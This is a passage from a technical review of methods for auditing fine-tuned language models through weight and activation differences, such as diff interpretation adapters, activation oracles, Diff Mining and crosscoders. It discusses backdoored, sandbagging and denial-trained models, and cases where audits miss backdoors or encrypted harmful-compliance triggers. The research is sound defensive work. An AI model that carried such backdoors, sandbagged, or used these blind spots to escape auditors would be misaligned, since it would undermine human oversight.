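where D is the adapter, M_i is tuned copy i, q is the question and y_it is token t of the correct answer for that copy. The question and the adapter are the same for all n copies, so only the diff distinguishes one example from another. To do better than guessing common answers, the adapter has to make the answer depend on the diff.

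The adapter changes the tuned model, but the result is the same as giving the diff to a separate interpreter. For one weight matrix,

(W + ΔW) + D = (W + D) + ΔW

The left side is the tuned model with the adapter. The right side is an interpreter, W + D, that stays the same in every audit and takes the diff as its input. The two are the same network because the order of addition doesn't matter. Goel and colleagues started the interpreter from the base model because the base model can already turn such weight changes into behaviour.

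Adding the diff to the interpreter's weights also avoids encoding it as text or tokens. A LoRA diff is the product of two thin matrices, and different pairs can give the same product, such as when one matrix is doubled and the other halved. *W2T* (2026), which trains a network to predict a LoRA adapter's attributes and performance from its weights, first has to convert equivalent pairs to a standard form. DIT doesn't need this step, because only the product affects the computation.

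### Finding hidden topics

In the first test, each of 4,760 models had been trained to mention one topic, but only when the user's message opened with a particular access code. To keep the topic hidden, training penalized any departure from the base model's replies when the code was wrong or missing. Each diff was a rank-1 LoRA. Goel and colleagues trained a rank-16 adapter on 4,660 of the diffs and kept 100 for testing. They asked each test model "What topic were you trained on?" without giving the code.

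A language model, o4-mini, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for its similarity to the true topic. For example, the answer "Artistic Expression" received a 4 when the topic was art exhibitions, and "Looping" received a 2 when the topic was the Möbius strip. The table gives average scores for adapters trained on five base models.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-1B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
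| Ask the tuned model directly | 1.17 | 1.21 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Twenty ordinary questions | 2.12 | 1.38 | 1.82 | 1.46 | 1.55 |
| Twenty questions, each with the code | 4.66 | 4.73 | 4.72 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| DIT | 4.29 | 4.76 | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.82 |

For the comparisons without DIT, o4-mini read the replies and guessed the topic. An auditor would not normally have the code, so the third row mainly confirms that the behaviour was present. DIT did about as well without the code on three of the five models. But its averages don't show that some answers missed the topic completely. On Gemma3-1B, 16% of the answers got the lowest score.

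Goel and colleagues also gave an investigator based on GPT-5.1 up to 20 messages to send to both the base and the tuned model. It did worse than the twenty fixed questions, perhaps because those resembled the fine-tuning questions and so were more likely to trigger the behaviour by accident. Raising the limit to 100 messages on Qwen3-4B helped little.

The method needs many examples. The score on Qwen3-4B was 2.32 with 36 training diffs, 3.78 with 145 and 4.73 with 1,165, after which it levelled off. The full set of 4,660 diffs cost roughly $75 in computing time, or about 1.6 cents each, not counting the text used for fine-tuning or the training of the adapter. The cost would be much higher for a large commercial model.

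The adapter also worked with triggers that were not in its training data. When the trigger was a zero-width space, an invisible character, the score was 4.66 with the character at the start of the message and 4.58 with it at a random position. The random-position result is a little less impressive because the score for twenty ordinary questions also rose, to 2.31, evidently because this trigger hid the topic less well.

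### Headlines and full fine-tuning

The second test required a whole sentence as the answer. GPT-4o mini wrote 100 short news stories for each of 8,860 invented headlines, spreading the headline's content over several sentences in each story. Goel and colleagues trained a rank-8 LoRA on each set of stories and tested how well the adapter could recover the headline. On 100 held-out diffs, it scored 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma3-4B.

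Asking the tuned model for a short news story and having o4-mini summarize it was simpler and came fairly close to DIT, scoring 3.65 and 4.11. DIT's advantage was therefore much smaller when the fine-tuned behaviour was not hidden and the auditor knew which prompt to use.

Some of the adapter's mistakes are plausible enough that an auditor without the original headlines would have no obvious reason to doubt them. In one headline, a coalition had gotten armed officers removed from school campuses, but in the adapter's version a coalition had gotten rid of school uniforms. In another, officials had taken money from a library project to repair roads, but in the adapter's version they had delayed the road repairs.

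Goel and colleagues had trained the hidden-topic adapter only on rank-1 diffs, and they then tested it on other kinds of fine-tuning. On LoRA diffs of rank 2 to 64, it scored between 4.54 and 4.88. On full fine-tuning it scored 4.58 for Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 for Qwen3-4B, where 31% of the answers got the highest score and 43% the lowest. The Qwen backdoors were working, since asking twenty questions with the code still scored 4.53. An adapter trained on LoRA diffs can therefore fail to report a behaviour that is present in a diff.

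### Where the adapters fail

DIT adapters trained for one task were hardly better than no adapter on the other. The topic adapter scored 1.25 for Qwen3-4B and 1.08 for Gemma3-4B on the headline diffs, and the headline adapter scored 1.22 and 1.16 on hidden topics. Each adapter had also learned to answer only one fixed question, although WeightDiffQA allows any question about the two models.

An adapter trained to report the access code instead of the topic gave no correct answers in 100 attempts on each of the five models. Goel and colleagues compare the problem to a program that prints "yes" only if a cryptographic hash of its input matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the program can tell that it might print "yes", but finding an input that works is practically impossible. They admit that the comparison is partly speculation. An auditor could try all 1,000 possibilities for a three-digit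 code, but this would not work for an arbitrary phrase.

The training diffs are also synthetic, and each contains a single behaviour or news event. A diff from several stages of commercial post-training would contain many.

Finally, an answer may be wrong, so an auditor should treat it as a prediction and test it. For example, the limited fine-tuning test from Kane and colleagues requires the auditor to name a behaviour in advance, and DIT could suggest one.

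### Introspection adapters

*Introspection Adapters* extends DIT to Llama 3.3 70B and a much wider range of behaviours, which is where DIT was weakest. Some of the training models have backdoors, some have habits that appear in only 6% to 15% of their training examples, some play harmful roles, and some sandbag, meaning they deliberately perform below their ability. A second training stage uses DPO to make accurate reports more likely than invented ones. The researchers consider the larger model their most important change to DIT.

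On AuditBench, whose models have learned to deny their hidden behaviours, an investigator using the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs. The next-best tool reached 53%, and the best earlier tool that uses the model's internals reached 44%. SVD rank truncation had a similar average in its own tests, without training on any labelled models. Without an investigator, the adapter correctly described 50 of the 56 models at least once.

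Experiments on smaller models suggest that unfamiliar behaviours are still difficult to report correctly. Training Qwen3-14B on seven behaviour categories instead of one raised its share of correct reports from 20.5% to 64.4% on new behaviours from the training categories. On AuditBench, the share rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then stopped improving.

The adapter also had some success detecting an attack designed to get past checks on training data. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests when the requests were encrypted. With five guesses allowed, a summary of the adapter's answers identified the harmful compliance in 57.8% of runs but never mentioned the encryption. As with DIT and the access codes, the adapter could describe the model's behavior but not the input that triggers it.

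#### False reports and older behaviours

The adapter tends to report one of the behaviours in its training set even when the model has none of them. In one test, it reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers from two models that sandbag, and in 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that don't. On those figures, a single report of sandbagging should raise an auditor's estimate that the model sandbags from, say, 10% to only about 19%.

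Adding models with harmless roles to the adapter's training set reduced its rate of correct reports on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suspect that the harmless examples taught the adapter not to expect harmful behaviour.

Another experiment tested whether the adapter reports only what is in the diff. For two AuditBench behaviours, 22% and 26% of answers were correct when the researchers fine-tuned the behaviour into the model after training the adapter. They then trained new adapters on a base model that already had the behaviour, so that it was not part of any diff. The new adapters still reported it in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 0% without an adapter. An auditor could therefore wrongly attribute an older behaviour to the latest stage of training. Running the adapter on the checkpoint from before that stage would be a useful control.

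A small intervention may be enough to draw out this information. On Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector to the activations in a single layer multiplied the rate of correct reports by 2.4. A rank-1 adapter in one layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. The tuned models apparently already represent much of what they learned in a form that is easy to put into words.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that a correct self-report isn't enough to show introspection. The model might work out the answer from the prompt, or ordinary processing might produce it without the model representing its own internal states. The first objection is weak against DIT, because all the test models receive the same prompt but need different answers. The second could still apply, but an auditor only needs the report to be accurate.

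### Changes that nobody intended

All these tests involve behaviours that researchers trained on purpose. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects instead. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B from Hugging Face and compared their replies to 1,523 harmful requests with those of the base models. They then trained adapters to report whether each model had become safer, riskier or neither in categories such as fraud and malware.

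In DIT, the adapter works in parallel with the diff and receives only the layer's input x. The new version of the adapter receives W·x, the output of the base weights, and ΔW·x, the part that fine-tuning added, as separate inputs, so it can process the effect of fine-tuning directly.

On unfamiliar Qwen models and unfamiliar categories, the new design gave the right direction of change in 56.3% of cases, compared with 47.0% for the standard adapter and 48.4% for always giving the most common answer from the training data. On Gemma, the new design scored 51.9%, barely above the 51.0% from always giving the most common answer. On familiar models with new categories, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations did better on average than either adapter. Unlike a classifier, these adapters can produce a written explanation, but they are not yet reliable at detecting side effects.

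### Oracles for activations and raw weights

DIT requires thousands of labelled diffs for each base model. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training a model to answer questions about activations instead. The oracle receives a question about the target model's activations, which are added to its own at placeholder positions in the prompt. It was trained on about a million examples of tasks such as predicting nearby text from an activation, and none of the examples came from a fine-tuned model.

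To audit fine-tuning, the researchers ran the base and tuned models on the same prompt and gave the oracle the difference between their activations. They tested this on six models trained to give bad advice in one area, such as finance. Half of the training data was ordinary chat. The oracle averaged 2 out of 5, the score for an answer that names the area but doesn't mention that the advice is bad. An earlier method that used the same activation differences did equally well. Activation oracles were also among the AuditBench tools whose best result was 44%.

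On models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses model internals. But Karvonen and colleagues caution that the oracle often guesses wrong and doesn't express uncertainty.

A third approach has a language model read the weights. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) convert each row of a weight matrix into an input token and ask the language model, or oracle, about anomalies such as dead neurons. Although the oracle was trained only on models with harmless anomalies, it gave a backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a clean one 93% of the time for a standard backdoor, and 81% of the time across four types of attack. It needs no base model to compare against. But the target models had only about 2,000 parameters, and at the threshold where the oracle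 caught 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of the clean models.

Reading weights this way seems to require special training. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested a general-purpose model without fine-tuning or tools. The model did the local arithmetic well, but when it named the classes that a network recognizes, it seemed to rely mostly on prior knowledge of public datasets. An auditor who pastes weights into a chatbot may get a plausible guess that has little to do with the weights.

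### Describing a random half of a diff

Redundancy is less of a problem for DIT than for methods based on individual weights. If two fine-tunes produce the same behaviour by changing different entries, they can still affect the model's activations in similar ways, and one adapter could describe both. The transfer from rank-1 to rank-64 diffs is consistent with this, as is an experiment in which Yoshida and colleagues swapped activations between models that had become safer and models that had become riskier. The adapters' answers depended most on the outputs of base weights in late layers. Those weights are identical in both models, so their outputs can differ only because of changes earlier in the computation.

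An oracle that takes raw weights as input doesn't have this advantage. Deleting half the entries of a diff and doubling the others changes much of that input, even if the tuned model behaves as before.

No published study appears to have tested DIT, introspection adapters or activation oracles on a diff with a random half of its entries deleted. Even if the behaviour survived the deletion, these methods might still fail, because the behaviour appears when the trigger is present and the auditor questions the model without it.

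The idealized rank-1 diff from the earlier discussion of redundancy, σ·u·vᵀ, has entries of equal size and a width of n = 4,096. For an input x with cosine similarity c to v, it adds an output of length σ‖x‖c along u. Keeping a random half of the entries and doubling them adds noise with a total length of about σ‖x‖/√n, but its component along u is only about σ‖x‖/n.

| Similarity of the input to v | Total noise, relative to the diff's output | Noise along u, relative to the diff's output |
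|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0.24% |
| 1/64, typical of an unrelated input | 100% | 1.6% |

Goel and colleagues suggest that the adapter may only need to set off some variant of the hidden behaviour to report its topic. If the adapter does this by pushing activations towards v, as the real trigger presumably does, the first row applies and deletion should do almost no harm. If it instead relies on faint traces of the diff on ordinary inputs, the total noise could be as large as the signal. The adapter might still succeed if it responds mainly to the direction u, but its training included no diffs with this kind of noise.

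The experiment would take little work, because Goel and colleagues have released their diffs and adapters. Researchers could multiply out each of the 100 held-out LoRA diffs, keep a random half of the entries, double the ones they kept and ask for the topic again. They should also repeat the twenty questions with the access code. If the score on those questions stayed near 4.7 while DIT's fell, deletion would have damaged the adapter's ability to describe the behaviour more than the behaviour itself.

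## Comparing the two models' activations and outputs

An auditor can also run the base and tuned models on the same text and compare their activations or predictions. As with Diff Interpretation Tuning, redundancy is less of an obstacle here, because different weight changes that produce the same behaviour must also produce similar changes somewhere in the activations or outputs. An auditor can measure this combined effect without knowing which weights contributed to it.

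Random deletion still adds some error. For one layer at a keep rate of 0.5, the error in an output's average change is about 1/√N of that change, where N is the number of agreeing terms for the average input. Running more text doesn't reduce this error, because the same entries are missing every time.

The main drawback of comparing activations and outputs is that the comparison covers only the inputs the auditor tries, whereas a weight diff applies to every possible input. An auditor is unlikely to type a backdoor's trigger by chance, so these methods depend on fine-tuning also detectably changing the model's activations or outputs on ordinary text.

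### Activation differences on unrelated text

Minder and colleagues found such a trace in narrowly tuned models, meaning models trained on a single subject or task. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), has five steps:

1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the base model's activation in the middle layer from the tuned model's.
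2. Average the differences over all the samples, which gives one vector for each of the five positions.
3. Translate each vector into a list of tokens.
4. Add a multiple of the vector to the tuned model's activations while it answers 20 ordinary chat prompts.
5. Give the tokens and the steered answers to an agent, here GPT-5, which tries to work out what the fine-tuning was for. The agent can also send a few prompts to both models.

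The averaging in step 2 removes differences that vary from text to text and keeps whatever fine-tuning adds regardless of the subject.

There are two ways to do the translation in step 3. The logit lens applies the model's final output matrix to the vector, as if it had come from the last layer. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats several words, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. It then replaces the activation at the question mark with the vector, which should make the model repeat whatever the vector represents.

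One test model had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. When the steered version was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply mentioned a "cosy cat coffee".

The 33 test models were fine-tuned from seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Besides the cat-loving model, 20 had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice in one area, and six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word. A grader scored the agent's description of each model from 1 to 5.

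| Information given to the agent | Prompts allowed | Models scoring 2 or more | Models scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent could score 2 by identifying only the general subject, so the 91% is less impressive than it sounds. For a model with false beliefs about baking, mentioning cakes was enough, even if the agent identified none of the false beliefs. The 91% also doesn't cover conventional backdoors, since none of the 33 models had one.

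However, ADL doesn't seem to need a very capable agent. With a weaker version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before answering, the chat-only success rate fell to 12%, but the rate with ADL and five prompts was 97%. ADL also worked on fully tuned models, where the traces were slightly stronger than with LoRA. That is an advantage over SVD rank truncation, whose successes were all on LoRA diffs.

The token lists still need interpretation. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explores describing the differences in sentences instead, using systems that learn to explain a model's activations without labelled examples. This is difficult partly because such a system learns from one model's activations but must also handle those of that model's fine-tuned versions.

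#### Why the trace appears

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by always expecting cakes. To test this, they took the part of the tuned model's activation that lies along the average difference and replaced it with the corresponding part from the base model. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents and, as expected from overfitting, made two of them better at predicting ordinary text. The third became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but its activations had changed so much that replacing other directions did similar damage.

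If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should weaken the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added different amounts of ordinary web text. Adding 4,000 web samples made the trace much weaker, and with 40,000 web samples the agents no longer averaged above 2 in any setting.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition removed the trace but also weakened the false beliefs considerably. The Qwen and Gemma models kept more of their false beliefs as the trace faded. A model can therefore retain much of what it learned after ADL has stopped working.

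Adding ordinary conversations to the harmful advice weakened the trace of emergent misalignment, but it was still detectable. The agent with ADL still outperformed the one with 50 prompts, and the models remained misaligned.

### Counting the tokens that fine-tuning promotes

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for traces in the outputs instead. They use the same logit differences as logit amplification but never generate text from them, so there is no amplification strength to choose. With their recommended settings, the procedure is:

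1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, for a total of 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, subtract the base model's logit for every token in the vocabulary from the tuned model's logit.
3. Record the 100 tokens with the largest increases.
4. Count how often each token appears in these records, and list the most frequent.

A token can reach the top of the list while remaining unlikely. In the amplification example, the hidden token's probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million, a gain of 6.9 in log-probability, but neither model would normally write it. The method requires the logits for the whole vocabulary and a shared tokenizer, but no access to the weights or activations.

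Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on Qwen3 1.7B models that had learned false facts about baking. The training data contained up to twice as much ordinary text as synthetic text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens and helped the agent make better guesses.

This comparison covered only one base model and one set of false facts. It also used the logit-lens version of ADL, which Minder and colleagues found weaker than Patchscope, so Diff Mining's lead over the full method may be smaller.

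Mixing in web text unexpectedly promoted pornographic tokens in many cases, perhaps because the web text contained them or because training on it partly reversed earlier training that had suppressed them. An auditor who saw only the list of promoted tokens might suspect that the developer had trained the model on pornography.

#### Separating several objectives

A single list of tokens combines everything that fine-tuning changed. Kocher and colleagues separate the changes with non-negative matrix factorization, which looks for groups of tokens that rise together. They build a matrix M with one row for each position and one column for each token. Its entries are the largest logit increases, with zeros elsewhere. They then find two smaller matrices, W and H, with no negative entries, such that M ≈ W·H. Here is a small example with columns for "cake", "oven", "code" and "script":

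```
[4 2 0 0]   [1 0]
[0 0 3 3] = [0 1] · [4 2 0 0]
[4 2 3 3]   [1 1]   [0 0 3 3]
```

Each row of H is a group of tokens, and each row of W gives each group's strength at one position. The third position contains both groups, but the factorization can separate them because each also appears alone at another position.

For a model with false beliefs about both cakes and comments in computer code, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding words, plus "Cake". A third contained almost only fragments in capital letters, apparently from the headings of the synthetic documents, so the method also picked up the format of the training data. The auditor has to choose how many groups to look for, which is difficult when the number of objectives is unknown.

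#### The model with 52 biases

Kocher and colleagues also tested the Llama 3.3 70B model that learned 52 supposed biases of reward models. The next table lists some of the promoted tokens and how often each ranked among the largest increases on English web text.

| Token | Share of positions | Related bias |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 60.6% | None in particular, but all 52 concern AI reward models |
| "Kotlin" | 14.9% | Penalizing a feature of the Kotlin programming language |
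| "chocolate" | 12.5% | Favouring recipes with chocolate |
| "aluminum" | 12.0% | Favouring the atomic numbers of chemical elements |
| "decimal" | 10.8% | Favouring needless decimal places |
| "for" | 7.7% | None |

The tokens were related to at least a third of the biases, or about 17, even though no prompts targeted those biases. For comparison, *Introspection Adapters* reports that the same model admitted to 16 behaviours, and rank truncation revealed three.

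These counts measure different things, though. Kocher and colleagues knew the full list of biases when they matched tokens to them, and counted "Tech", for instance, as a match for a habit of urging users to keep up with technology. An auditor without the list might guess that chocolate mattered but could hardly infer from "Kotlin" which feature of the language the model avoids.

The results also depended on the text. On multilingual text, the method promoted colour words, which match a bias about Spanish replies. On mathematical word problems, it promoted "odds", which matches a bias about how to write probabilities. An auditor should therefore try several kinds of text, including text in other languages.

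The Spanish bias was one of the five that researchers excluded from DPO, but the model had been trained on synthetic documents about it. A promoted token may therefore indicate only that training covered a subject, not that the model acts on it.

### Copying activations between models

Neither method shows which parts of the model produce a behaviour. An auditor who already has prompts that trigger the behaviour can run both models on them, copy selected activations from the base model into the tuned one, and see whether the behaviour stops. The technique comes from research on function vectors, in which researchers copy the outputs of attention heads from one prompt to another within a single model.

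An exploratory experiment in 2026 copied activations from the base model into a Qwen2.5-7B model with a LoRA adapter trained on bad medical advice. A search over 1,008 parts of the model selected 17 attention heads. With the base model's activations copied into those heads, the tuned model gave 27 safe answers to 36 medical questions, compared with 3 without the copying and 30 from the base model. On a multiple-choice version of the test, copying activations into 17 random parts had a much smaller effect.

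The parts the adapter changed most were not the ones that affected the behaviour most, which is another reason not to locate a behaviour by the size of the weight changes. But the sample was small, the experiment used a single random seed, and its author considers the figures only illustrative.

### Backdoors that leave no trace on ordinary text

Researchers have usually tested these methods on different models and scored them differently. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several of them on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Each method produced ranked lists of tokens, and the researchers checked how high a word describing the backdoor's behaviour appeared. A real auditor would not know which word to look for, so the test compares the methods but does not measure how often an audit would succeed.

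The twelve test cases were six backdoored models and a variant of each that behaved much like the base model when the trigger was absent. On the original six, Diff Mining did as well as any other method. On the variants, both Diff Mining and ADL ranked the relevant word far lower.

The best method overall translates the strongest singular directions of the weight diff into tokens, using an estimate of how the later layers transform each direction. In 11 of the 12 cases, a relevant word was among the first ten tokens. But Petrowitsch and colleagues also built backdoors that the weight-based methods missed and that ADL and Diff Mining still detected. An auditor with access to both models should therefore use both kinds of method.

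### Differences between runs of the same training

Any diff comes from one run of a training recipe, and a second run would have produced a different diff. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured how different. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. On 500 text samples, they found which features in an earlier layer tend to be active together with which features in a later one, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. The distance between two models is

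D = 1 − (pairs in both lists) / (pairs in either list)

They trained each model several times, changing the random seed, and compared the distances between runs with the distances from the base model.

| Training | Distance between runs | Distance from base | Runs farther from base than any two runs from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
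| DPO, Qwen3-1.7B, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly stood out. DPO was borderline, with three of four runs standing out after 12 steps and again after 60. Reinforcement learning (RL) did not stand out, although it had improved the model's accuracy on its task. The RL runs were short and light, and varied in length and reward, so the result is only weak evidence about large-scale RL.

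More runs give stronger evidence, and a larger effect does not make up for having few. If training changed the model no more than rerunning it would, the base would be like one more run. With k runs, each of the k + 1 models would be equally likely to be the odd one out, so the probability that the base is farther from every run than any two runs are from each other would be at most 1/(k + 1). Four runs therefore can't give a p-value below 0.2, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 runs. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT models, and all of them stood out.

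A training stage can also make the same change in every run without leaving the tuned models farther from the base than from each other. As an idealized case, suppose distances are Euclidean and each run combines a shared change of size c with its own random change of size e, all at right angles to one another. Each tuned model is then √(c² + e²) from the base, and any two tuned models are √2·e apart. The distance to the base is larger only if c is greater than e. If c equals e, the two distances are the same, even though half of each run's squared change is shared. Comparing directions would reveal the shared part, because the diffs from two runs would have a cosine similarity of 0.5, instead of the roughly 0 expected if nothing were shared.

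#### Choosing a baseline for an audit

A change that appears only in the run that produced the released model is still real, and the auditor has to consider how it affects that model's behavior. Reruns matter when the auditor wants to claim that a change is unusual or that a certain kind of training caused it. Without them, a strange token in a Diff Mining list could be an accident of the random seed. Chen and colleagues have not applied their test to ADL or Diff Mining, so the variation in those token lists between runs is unknown.

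Outside auditors usually can't rerun a commercial pipeline. Even for Tülu 3, an open pipeline built on Llama 3.1 8B, Chen and colleagues had only one checkpoint each for the SFT and DPO stages. For the RL stage, they had two models trained from the same DPO checkpoint, but with different algorithms. The RL stage changed the model no more than the two RL models differed from each other. With a single pair of runs, the p-value can't be below one third.

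A second kind of baseline tests whether a method has found the behaviour or only the subject of the training data. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls showed that two apparent successes were misleading. In one, refusal words had seemed to reveal a LoRA backdoor. In the other, a method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as highly in the control model, where the trigger had no effect. An outside auditor could approximate such controls by fine-tuning the base model on harmless data similar to what the developer says it used.

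### Narrow test models and production training

Minder and colleagues argue that narrowly tuned models don't represent ordinary post-training well. They used ADL to compare three pretrained models with the developers' own chat versions and found little or no readable trace of the chat training. The traces were faint in three vision-language models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food and remote-sensing images, but an agent with only the ADL results still did better than one with 50 prompts.

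Production training should be harder to interpret because ADL combines all the changes at a token position into one average vector, and Diff Mining keeps only 100 tokens at each position. A run that teaches reasoning, coding, tool use and a new tone will fill much of that space with harmless changes. Factorization can separate changes that appear on different texts, but it can't recover a token that Diff Mining didn't keep.

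The model with 52 biases suggests that having many changes doesn't by itself make the comparison fail. However, it was an unusually favourable case because its synthetic training documents repeatedly named the biases. Kocher and colleagues also ran Diff Mining on a widely used model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning of its R1 model. The leading tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". These tokens describe the change well, but that change affects nearly every answer, and a rare hidden behaviour would leave a much weaker signal.

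The order of training may also matter. Minder and colleagues compared five false-fact models with the original pretrained models instead of the chat models, so the difference included all of the chat training. The agent did about as well as before, which suggests that a narrow final stage can be detectable even when the auditor has to use a much earlier checkpoint. They did not test broad training after the narrow stage. Later stages might hide the trace of a suspicious dataset used early in training without removing the behaviour it taught.

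## Finding new features with crosscoders

A broad update can hide a rare change from both the Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining. A crosscoder is meant to separate the rare change from the broad one by splitting the activations of two models into thousands of features and showing which model uses each one. An auditor can then examine the features that only the tuned model seems to have.

Crosscoders build on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which approximates an activation *h* as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

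h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d_j is a fixed direction, f_j is the strength of feature j on the current token, and b is a constant. An encoder computes the strengths from *h*, and a decoder stores the directions. Training reduces the approximation error while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. The dictionary has many more features than *h* has entries, because models seem to represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

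### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey and colleagues extended this idea to pairs of models in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). Their encoder reads the activations of both models on the same token and gives each feature a single strength. Each model then has its own decoder:

base activation ≈ b_base + Σ f_j · d_j,base

tuned activation ≈ b_tuned + Σ f_j · d_j,tuned

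Training minimizes the loss

½ · (error_base + error_tuned) + μ · Σ f_j · (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,tuned‖)

The second term is an L1 penalty, which grows with the strength of every active feature and the lengths of its two decoder vectors. The number μ sets its weight. If only the tuned model uses a feature, a base vector for that feature would add to the penalty without reducing the error, so training should shrink the base vector to zero. The lengths can therefore sort the features, using

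relative norm = ½ · (1 + (‖d_tuned‖ − ‖d_base‖) / the larger of the two)

This is 0 if the tuned vector has no length, 0.5 if the lengths are equal, and 1 if the base vector has no length. Here are four invented features:

| Feature | Base length | Tuned length | Relative norm | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.55 | Shared (0.4–0.6) |
| Refusing a request | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.98 | Tuned-only (0.9–1.0) |
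| Web page footers | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.06 | Base-only (0–0.1) |
| Polite greetings | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | None of the three |

A feature counts as tuned-only if its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its tuned vector. In this example, the auditor would start with refusals and might also look at greetings, which the tuned model represents twice as strongly as the base model does.

### Features that only look new

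Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the sorting can go badly wrong. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using 100 million tokens of web and chat text. In the results, 3,176 features appeared to be tuned-only, but most were also present in the base model. They traced these errors to two effects of the L1 penalty.

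The first is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty removes a base vector that was still useful. A simplified case with squared error shows how. Suppose a feature is active at strength 1 and its concept has size *s* in one model's activations. If the decoder vector has length *a*, that model's part of the loss is

½(s − a)² + μa

The minimum is at a = s − μ, or at a = 0 if s is smaller than μ. With μ = 0.3, a concept of size 1 in the tuned model gets a vector of length 0.7. If the same concept has size 0.25 in the base model, its vector there has length 0, so the relative norm is 1 even though the base model represents the concept at a quarter of the tuned model's strength.

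The second effect is latent decoupling, in which one shared concept becomes two features. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same way, and a shared feature has decoder vectors of length 1 in each. When the feature activates at strength 1, its penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A tuned-only feature and a base-only feature, each active at strength 1, could together produce the same reconstruction, with penalties of 0 + 1 and 1 + 0. The total is again 2, so the loss does not favor the shared feature.

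Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a tuned-only and a base-only feature pointed in nearly the same direction. About 60% of the pairs were active mainly on different texts. In these, the two models seem to represent a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts, which is a real difference but not a new concept.

#### Testing whether a feature is really new

Their test, latent scaling, asks how much of a supposedly tuned-only feature is in the base model's activations. For each model, it finds the multiple β of the feature's tuned contribution that best fits the activations *h* over many tokens:

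β = Σ f · (h · d_tuned) / (‖d_tuned‖² · Σ f²)

The ratio β_base/β_tuned should be near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for a shared one. Suppose a feature is active at strength 1 on ten tokens and its tuned vector has length 1. If the concept appears at size 2 in the tuned model's activations on all ten tokens, β_tuned is 2. If it appears at size 2 in the base model's activations on only six of them, β_base is 1.2 and the ratio is 0.6.

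The same calculation can tell the two artefacts apart. After complete shrinkage, the missing concept is in the reconstruction error, the part of the base activation that the crosscoder did not reconstruct. After latent decoupling, it is in the reconstruction, because other features supplied it. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as specific to the tuned model if the ratio is below 0.2 for the reconstruction error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

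#### Replacing the penalty

To fix this, they train with BatchTopK, an existing method that limits the number of active features instead of penalizing their strength. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n·k strongest activations and sets the rest to zero, with k = 100 in the main experiment. A useful base vector no longer adds a penalty, so shrinking it to zero no longer lowers the loss. Splitting a shared concept into two features now uses two of the n·k places instead of one.

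The next table compares the two kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. A tuned-only feature counts as false if its latent-scaling ratio is above 0.6.

| Tuned model | Tuned-only, L1 | False | Tuned-only, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
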